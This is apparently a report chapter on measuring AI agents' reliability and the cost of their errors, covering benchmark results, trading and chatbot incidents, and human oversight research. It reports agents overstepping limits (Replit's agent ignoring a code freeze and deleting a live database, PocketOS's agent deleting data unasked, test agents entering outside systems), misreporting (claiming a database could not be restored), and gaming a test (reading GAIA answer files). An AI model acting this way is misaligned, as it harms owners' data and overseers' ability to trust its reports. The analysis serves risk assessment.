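Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher success rates rather than better self-assessment. An agent that always reported 99% confidence would have a calibration score of 0.60 at Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on τ-bench and 0.82 at Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The models' actual scores were 0.60 and 0.81, so the newer model could have scored better just by succeeding more often, with no change in its confidence. Its discrimination of 0.52 fits this explanation, since an agent that is almost equally confident about every task can't distinguish its successes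 from its failures.

That explanation doesn't work for every model. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of GAIA tasks and had a calibration score of 0.88. For the gap between its confidence and accuracy to be that small, its average stated confidence can't have been more than about 75%. It also had a discrimination score of 0.76, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Even with a score of 0.76, an agent can be as confident in many of its wrong answers as in its correct ones. If a firm picked one correct and one incorrect GAIA answer at random, GPT-5.5 would fail to give the correct one higher confidence about a quarter of the time. The τ-bench scores are also uncertain because they are based on few failed runs, only 16 for GPT-5.5. Firms that want to use an agent's confidence to decide which work a person reviews therefore need to measure discrimination on their own tasks.

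### Wrong charges and refunds

A customer service agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. No harm follows because the caller is the real customer, but a fraudster who guessed a reference could also get a booking changed. A test that checks only the final database would count this as a success.

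Researchers examined the full record of each τ-bench conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation across all models, which is a concern for firms that want agents to handle payments.

The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, broke at least one rule in 64% of runs. The most recent models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, did so in 5% and 6% of runs. This suggests a large improvement since 2024, but no clear improvement between the two OpenAI models.

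GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on safety, but its violations had an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5, so at least one must have been high severity. An agent that handled 250,000 conversations a year and broke a rule in 6% of them would do so 15,000 times. This projection is only illustrative, because benchmark tasks may be harder than ordinary customer requests.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

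One objection to the study is that firms don't need to measure reliability separately, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. On this view, developers should focus on raising success rates, and reliability will improve as a result.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when agents succeed every time or nearly so. They note that current agents fall far short of that on realistic tests, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same success rate can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks each time, so engineers can identify and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

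The study's results support this reply. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 have almost the same success rate on τ-bench, but their discrimination scores are 0.52 and 0.72. A firm could make some use of GPT-5.5's confidence to find mistakes, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's would be almost useless. GPT-5.5 also broke rules at least as often as GPT-5.2, even though its success rate was 19 percentage points higher.

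The objection is stronger for consistency than the paper suggests. Pass^k can never fall below the success rate raised to the power k. An agent with an 80% success rate could have a pass^8 as low as 17%, but at 99% the minimum is 92%. A high enough success rate therefore guarantees a high pass^k, even if the agent is not perfect. Separate measures are most useful for checking whether the remaining errors are mild or easy to spot, because a high success rate guarantees neither.

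Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that higher consistency scores are not always better. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its approach may find a way around an obstacle. But most of the business tasks in this report require consistency. For example, two customers with the same claim should get the same decision.

### Faults in the tests

Errors in a benchmark can look like errors by an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 52.8% and a calibration score of 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.77 on the 26 checked tasks. This is partly because an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

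Faults in a test setup can also inflate an agent's score. When the Princeton group examined its GAIA setup, it found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers. In many cases the agent had also gone straight to websites that host GAIA's answers. The group blocked both routes before producing its final results. It also found that missing software had made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file.

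The study is also limited to two benchmarks, and it tests each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and directs its work. A firm that uses another scaffold could get quite different results from the same model. A language model judges the severity of violations and may make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since some work better at a higher setting.

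The small number of tasks also makes close comparisons unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 on τ-bench by two runs out of 78. Even if all 78 runs were independent, GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because each task was run three times, and runs of the same task are not independent.

### Tests closer to business use

Customer service is a useful test of business work because it combines conversation, company rules and actions with consequences. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, publishes the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which uses the successor to τ-bench. GPT-5.1 has the highest success rate, 80.0%, ahead of two newer models from September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Sonnet 5.5 is the fastest at 71 seconds per task, and the Xiaomi model costs only 1.5 cents per task.

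An older model's lead could mean that agents have stopped improving at this work. It could also arise because the test, like the original, contains faulty tasks that no agent can pass, or because the gaps between models are within the margin of error. OpenRouter ranks models by a single representative run, so its figures can't show which agents would solve the same tasks every time.

Adelante's *gpt-5.5 for customer support agents* separates different kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 correctly resolved about 95% of routine support tickets under a store's policy. It handed staff every case that needed a person, along with 5% of those it could have solved itself. These two percentages account for almost all the routine tickets, so most of its failures there may have been unnecessary handovers, which waste an employee's time but don't put a wrong decision into effect.

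The same agent did worse when a customer tried to trick it. In 3 of 18 such tests, it changed records in a way the policy prohibited. With so few tests, the true rate could be from about 4% to 41%. Adelante also appears to be a vendor rather than an independent laboratory. Still, a firm that looked only at routine tickets would conclude that the agent's errors were harmless.

An agent's score also depends on how the test counts tasks blocked by safeguards. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, ran its AutomationBench on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says that any intervention by its safeguards counted as a failure because no other model was available to take over, and that the model would score higher in practice. Someone estimating losses should record blocked tasks separately from wrong payments, even though both lower the success rate.

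*T1-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to a wider range of service work. A simulated customer asks an agent to search, book, change or cancel something, and the agent must keep track of the conversation and earlier results. The data stay fixed, so researchers can repeat the same test to measure pass^k, but the simulated customer is still a stand-in for a firm's real customers.

### How many trials a low error rate takes

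The success rates in these tests are mostly around 80%, and a few dozen tasks are enough to show that an agent fails that often. Showing that an agent almost never fails takes far more. Suppose it completes n independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

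**(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n**

If an agent completes n trials without an error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without an error, a firm can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%.

| To show an error rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
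| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Each failure raises the number of trials a firm needs to show that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%, to about 4,700 with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The firm should set the number of trials in advance, because testing until the results look good makes a bad agent more likely to pass.

An agent that meets the limit may also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If its true error rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%. An agent therefore needs an error rate of about a tenth of the limit to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no errors.

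Under this rule, the month-long pilot in the earlier example could establish little. The agent made a severe error once in 100,000 actions, and the pilot covered 20,000. If the firm saw no severe errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3 in 20,000, or 15 in 100,000. Over a year of 250,000 actions, that would mean up to about 37 severe errors, although the true expected number is 2.5.

Someone also has to check the results. At two minutes per check, checking 2,995 trials would take about 100 hours, and checking 299,572 would take almost 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time employee. An automatic check would be cheaper, but it would need to miss very few errors. If it missed half of them, the agent's measured error rate would be half its true rate.

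Older industries set failure limits that are even harder to test. The strictest level of the industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure to demonstrate. Aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error. Testing alone can't supply that much evidence, so these industries also set requirements for how engineers design and build a system.

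### When more runs add little evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Repeated runs of one task don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of the situations it meets in practice and never fails on the rest. A firm picks 100 situations at random and runs each 30 times, for a total of 3,000 trials. There is a 37% chance that the agent fails on none of the 100. All 3,000 trials would then succeed and seem to show an error rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

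Running an agent repeatedly on the same task measures how stable it is on that task, but finding out how many kinds of work it can do requires new tasks. An agent with a perfect score on all 26 τ-bench tasks could still have an error rate of up to about 11% on similar tasks, however many times it repeated those 26. With a perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks, the limit would be 1.8%.

Real work also changes, so a record from the spring may not cover what customers ask in December. If a supplier updates the model or the firm rewrites its instructions, the old trials tested an agent that the firm no longer uses. Traditional engineering defines reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance all the requests, websites and tools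 they will encounter.

A firm can run fewer trials by testing only the tasks where severe errors can occur. Suppose they can occur only on large refunds, which make up 1% of the work. To show that severe errors occur in less than 0.01% of all tasks, the firm would need 29,956 clean trials drawn from its ordinary work. If it tested only large refunds, it would need to show a severe error rate below 1%, which takes 299 clean trials. This works only if the firm knows where severe errors can occur. If the agent can also do serious damage while handling a routine change of address, the 299 trials won't detect it.

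## What one mistake can cost in trading, communications and code

Two agents with the same error rate can cost their owners very different amounts, because the cost of an error depends largely on how the firm deploys the agent. The firm determines how large an action the agent may take, how many people or systems it can reach, and how quickly someone can stop or undo an error. These choices all affect L, the average loss per uncaught error in the expected-loss formula.

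### What makes an error severe

The damage from one mistake depends partly on how fast the system acts, the largest action it is allowed to take, and how many people or systems the error affects. A fast system can repeat an error thousands of times before a person reacts. An agent that can pay invoices of up to $500 can't lose $1 million on a single invoice. A wrong sentence in an email to one customer misleads only that customer, while the same sentence in a newsletter may mislead all customers.

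The cost also depends on how long the error continues before someone stops it, and how much of its effect they can undo. For an error that repeats, a rough formula combines these factors:

**loss = harm per minute × minutes until stopped × share that cannot be undone + cost of repair**

Suppose an agent wrongly issues five $40 refunds a minute. If staff stop it after three hours, it has paid out $36,000. If they recover half of that and spend $4,000 doing so, the firm loses $22,000. Stopping the agent after six minutes would have limited the payout to $1,200.

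A single large action, such as deleting a database, does its direct harm before anyone can interrupt it. The loss depends mainly on what the action destroys and whether the firm can restore it. Recovery time also matters, since a shop without its order records loses sales every hour until it gets them back.

### Knight Capital: a small error repeated millions of times

Conventional trading software caused Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, to lose over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The case predates AI agents but is still useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed it in detail.

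According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's system took each customer order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The system still contained an old function for sending these smaller orders, which Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter used to stop the function, and did not test the function again.

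In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had turned on the old function. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders reached that server and turned on the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders.

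In about 45 minutes, the old function turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The individual trades were unremarkable, but together they left Knight holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and having to buy back another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. The loss averaged about $115 per trade, or $2.2 million per customer order.

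Knight had several chances to stop the error sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. If the position grew evenly over the 45 minutes, it passed $2 million in under a second.

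Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Noticing a problem early helps little unless someone knows how to stop it and has the authority to do so.

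### Citigroup: one very large error

Citigroup's 2022 trading error was also made by a person, not an AI agent. On 2 May, a trader at its London firm meant to sell a basket (a group of shares traded together) worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of $444 billion.

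The trader checked the value before continuing. But the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a missing data feed had caused the system to use a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The order then passed through a series of checks:

| Check | What it did |
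|---|---|
| 711 warnings in one pop-up window | Trader overrode every warning that could be overridden |
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stopped 58 orders worth $248bn |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196bn | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Trading system's entry checks | Rejected 7 orders worth $7bn |
| Automatic controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163bn |
| Monitoring staff | Did not stop any orders |
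| Trader | Noticed the error and cancelled the rest after about 14 minutes |

The pop-up showed only 18 warnings at a time, and the trader could override them all without scrolling through the rest. One warning should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the value could not be found. The final confirmation did show a total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

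The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 alerts, while the FCA reports 58 blocked orders. Both figures can be correct if some orders broke more than one limit.

The trader could not override the hard blocks, but Citigroup had set them very high. One allowed up to $2 billion per stock, about 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. Citigroup's New York desk also had a $4 billion limit on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the entire order, but the London desk had no such limit. Even the New York limit would have let through a basket 69 times the intended size, so such a limit caps the loss from an error but does not prevent smaller errors.

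Slow execution also helped. The software spread the sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, when the trader cancelled the order. If it had sent everything to the market at once, the trader would have had no time to correct the mistake.

The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave and had handed the job to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. That desk was busy phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. If sales had continued at their average rate until that email, Citigroup would have sold about another $2 billion of shares, although the suspended orders would probably have slowed the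 sales.

The trader found the error at 09:07, when a different screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader had expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million, more than the trading loss. The fines were for weak controls as well as the incident, and the PRA's fine covered about four years. A firm that counts only the direct loss from an error may therefore miss most of the cost.

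### When half an action is worse than none

A smaller Citigroup loss, also described by the PRA, occurred because staff responded to only one of two failed orders. In May 2018, a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares. They did not notice that the sale had failed too until the market had closed.

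The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. If both trades had failed, it would have lost nothing on them.

Many business tasks have paired actions like these. For example, an agent may cancel a customer's old booking before it makes a new one, or pay a supplier before it records the payment. If a safeguard or a fault stops the agent between the two, the customer has no booking, or the supplier gets paid twice. The harm therefore depends on where the agent stops as well as what it gets wrong.

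### What the trading cases mean for agents

An AI agent could make the Citigroup trader's error, since it also has to enter the right number in the right field. It could also repeat a small error many times, as Knight's software did. In the airline tests described earlier, wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Each is usually small, because a refund rarely exceeds the ticket price, but an agent that can refund up to $200 at a time, with no limit on the total, can pay out $200,000 in a thousand refunds.

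These cases are better evidence of how losses grow and which checks work than of what an agent's typical error would cost. Knight and Citigroup were large firms with direct access to stock markets, and their own orders moved prices against them. Few agents in ordinary offices can do anything comparable.

### Communications: when a firm must honour what its chatbot says

An error in a message costs money when someone acts on it. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website that stated the correct rule.

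Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund. Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which handles small claims.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the claim met every requirement (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

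Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the website against another.

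A third defence, that Air Canada's contract terms protected it, failed because the airline did not provide the relevant terms. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees. The decision contains two arithmetic errors. Its figures for the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares should be C$464.23, not C$474.23. By the tribunal's method, Moffatt should have received C$20 more. Human work also contains errors that get past every check, and most of them, like these, do little harm.

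### How far the Air Canada decision goes

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and an airline that submitted its contract as evidence might do better. Negligence also depends on whether a firm took reasonable care, so a firm that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have an argument that Air Canada did not make. However, the tribunal's broad statement that a company is responsible for everything on its website leaves less room for that argument.

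The requirement of reasonable reliance also protects firms. Moffatt believed a plausible answer to an ordinary question, but someone who tricked a chatbot into offering a one-dollar flight would find it harder to show that they reasonably relied on the offer.

But a firm whose agent also paid the refund would be in a weaker position than Air Canada, because it would have to recover the money from a customer who may have done nothing wrong.

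### Small claims and large audiences

A loss of C$650 is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. Air Canada acknowledged the error 89 days after the chatbot gave Moffatt the answer. If ten customers a day had relied on it during that time, at the same cost each, the total would have been about C$580,000. The figure of ten a day is hypothetical, as the decision doesn't include the number of other customers who received the answer.

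Whether a firm learns of such an error depends on who loses by it. Moffatt had a reason to complain and a screenshot of the chatbot's promise. If the chatbot had instead told customers that no reduced fare existed, some would have paid full price without ever learning of the mistake. Such errors can go on for much longer because nobody has a reason to report them.

Mass messages leave even less time to catch a mistake, because the firm can't unsend them. Suppose an agent emails 40,000 customers a discount that the firm never approved. If 2% use it and each saves $30, honouring it costs $24,000. A correction an hour later may reduce the number who use it. If the email instead contained one customer's medical details, a correction would not undo the disclosure to the other 39,999 recipients.

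### Code: Replit and the deleted database

Programmers can usually reverse an error in code by restoring an earlier version that worked. But restoring the program does not bring back customer records that an agent has deleted. Severe coding errors therefore often involve what the agent does to a firm's data or live systems while working on the code.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. After nine days of work, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

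Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent made changes anyway, and when a query returned no data, it ran commands that destroyed the database. The test and live databases were the same, though Lemkin had assumed they were separate.

The capital letters did not restrict the agent, which still had access to the live data. SaaStr says that Replit's system offered no way to enforce a true freeze at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and that the company began to separate test and live databases automatically.

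The agent then made a second error, which could have been worse than the first. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the restore function did work. Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", but his own post is the better evidence. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the function.

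SaaStr describes the false statement as deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it could have produced a confident answer without any information about whether it was true. Either way, a less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up, or started to rebuild the database by hand, turning a reversible error into a permanent loss.

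### PocketOS: nine seconds

A similar deletion took place on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway, that deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that this took nine seconds.

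Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. That account isn't good evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, which may be plausible without describing what led to the action.

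The setup made the error severe. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The agent also had credentials with broad permissions, which let it reach the live system while doing work that should have affected only a test version.

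PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware, customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that command too.

Other customers received different answers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asked about data deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent. Yet according to a reply posted after the PocketOS incident in another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway kept safeguards for recovering from exactly this kind of deletion. The customer in that thread had erased data inside a database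 that still existed, and was told that this was a very different situation.

A firm may therefore not know whether it can reverse an action until it tries. The only reliable way to find out in advance is to delete a copy and try to restore it.

### Was the agent to blame, or the setup?

Crane criticizes both the agent and Railway, but TechSpot reports that he put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. This is reasonable, because the agent's decision would have caused little harm if there had been separate backups, a delay before deletion or narrower permissions.

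Abdelwahab argues that people, unlike agents, know why they are running a command, and stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake. This is plausible for an engineer about to delete a live database, but it is too generous to people in general. Knight's staff knew something was wrong and made it worse by changing seven more servers.

The two explanations are compatible. In the expected-loss formula, the agent's tendency to make such decisions affects the error rate, while the backups, delays and permissions affect the loss per error. PocketOS could do little about the model's tendencies, but it could have kept a backup somewhere else. Crane and Abdelwahab both have an interest in the matter, since Crane was a customer who lost data and Abdelwahab writes for the company that hosted it.

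### Slips and actions beyond the agent's authority

The cases include two kinds of error that a firm needs to count separately. One is a slip, a mistake in doing the assigned task, such as the Citigroup trader's entry in the wrong field. The other is acting beyond authority, which means doing something that nobody asked for or that instructions forbid, as the agents at SaaStr and PocketOS did.

The task usually limits the harm from a slip, but an agent that acts beyond its authority can do as much harm as its access allows. If an agent gets the amount of a $20 refund wrong, a limit of $200 per refund keeps the loss below $200. If the same agent can also delete the customer database, it could erase every customer record while handling that refund. A firm that reviews only large refunds would not catch this, because the refund was small.

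Authority and access are easy to confuse. PocketOS's agent had working credentials, so the hosting system treated the deletion as valid. PocketOS had not authorized the agent to delete the data, but nothing in the system recorded this.

Some cases are hard to classify. A chatbot that offers a refund against company policy has answered a question wrongly, but it has also made a promise that only the firm should be able to make. The agent at SaaStr might have ignored the freeze or lost track of it over a long session. A firm can avoid guessing at an agent's reasons by comparing what the agent did with what the firm had permitted.

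In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during security tests, some of their agents had gone beyond the tests and entered the computer systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. Because the tests were of hacking ability, they do not indicate how often an agent doing office work would act this way. The incidents do show that an agent's error can harm people who never chose to use it.

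### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases shows how often such errors happen. Estimating that requires the total number of similar tasks that agents carried out. Suppose that agents worldwide delete one live database a year. The news reports would look the same whether agents carried out a million database tasks that year or a billion. With a million, the risk is one in a million per task, and a firm with 10,000 such tasks a year has a 1% chance of a deletion. With a billion, the firm's chance is 0.001%.

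Case reports also favour dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, over small ones, such as an $80 overpayment to a supplier. Suppose that 990 of an agent's errors cost $100 each, nine cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,190. Someone who read only about the largest error would overestimate the average by a factor of more than 800. Someone who excluded that error as a freak event would get an average of $189, less than a sixth of the true figure.

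The Knight and Citigroup errors are also better documented than the Replit and PocketOS deletions. Regulators could demand records from Knight and Citigroup, and both firms settled with them on the basis of detailed findings. The accounts of the deletions come mostly from the customers and companies involved, who had reputations to protect and, in some cases, products to sell. No independent investigator has published a comparable reconstruction of either deletion, so the agents' exact sequence of actions is less certain.

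Published cases are mostly failures of human oversight and include very few errors that someone caught in time. If an employee stops an agent from deleting a database, there is no loss to report and usually no article. A firm therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of an agent's errors its staff will catch.

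## How well people catch agents' mistakes

A firm that doesn't trust an agent to act alone usually asks an employee to check its work. Earlier examples assumed that these reviewers catch up to 90% of errors. Measured rates can be far lower, and they tend to fall as the agent's errors become rarer.

### The ironies of automation

Psychologists studied people who supervise automatic systems long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

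Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

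An operator needs to know what a system is doing before taking over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of how the plant was running. Someone who has only been monitoring has to act with much less information, and an agent may also leave them less time. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too quickly for a person supervising it to understand the command and stop it.

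Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who spend long enough monitoring may become inexperienced, and that emergencies require more skill than ordinary work. The first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and she was concerned that their successors would never have that chance. The same could happen in a claims department if an agent settles all the simple claims that new staff used to learn on.

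Bainbridge's last objection applies even to an alert expert. A firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions, which she called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the person can follow, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Much office work is easier to check than a power station. An employee can read a draft reply to a customer without time pressure, and Bainbridge herself thought people could be impressive problem solvers under those conditions. But an employee who approves an agent's actions, unlike her plant operators, faces constant requests. This can cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention from being asked to approve many routine actions. Both jobs are difficult partly because almost everything the person checks is fine.

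### People miss rare errors more often

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how well people find things that rarely appear, such as a knife in a suitcase. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

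Habit partly explains why people miss agents' mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of mammogram reading, notes that when targets are rare, people may get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Reviewers can get used to approving an agent's actions in the same way. If an agent gets 99% of its actions right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will also be right 99% of the time.

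Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it affects radiologists and US airport security officers, and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

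This matters for severe errors, which in the running example are about a thousand times rarer than routine ones. A reviewer who reliably catches wrong dates and misspelt names may still approve the one command that deletes the customer records. Severe errors may be easier to notice than routine ones, but these experiments didn't test that, because they varied how often a target appeared and not how much harm it would do.

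They also tested how well people find objects in pictures, which is a different task from reading an agent's proposed action. The effect has appeared in so many kinds of search that it probably occurs in reading too, but the drop could be much larger or smaller.

### A better AI may get less scrutiny

Reviewers may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and people accept suggestions more easily from a system with a good record.

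Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a model in which the reviewer behaves quite rationally. In simplified form, the reviewer can accept the AI's recommendation, which is right with probability P, or work out the right answer at a personal cost C. If being right is worth 1 to the reviewer, accepting the recommendation is worth P on average and checking it is worth 1 − C. The reviewer therefore checks only if:

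**P < 1 − C**

Suppose C is 0.1. The reviewer checks a recommendation that is 85% likely to be right, and always ends up with the right answer. A recommendation that is 95% likely to be right isn't worth checking, so 5% of the final decisions are wrong, and the better AI has led to worse decisions. This example unrealistically assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same conflict would remain without that assumption.

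Under this model, a firm and its reviewers may also disagree about how much checking is enough, because an error that costs the firm $4 million may only mean an awkward meeting for the reviewer. The firm would want someone to check a recommendation that is 99.9% likely to be right, but a reviewer with 300 more to get through that day might reasonably skip the check.

Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each judge 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters received either no help or help from an AI that was about 75%, 85% or almost 100% accurate. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

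The main results cover the last 32 applications, which came after a practice period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figures for recruiters are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of recruiters' decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
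| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI may have led people to make more effort, rather than the better one leading them to make less. The other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly.

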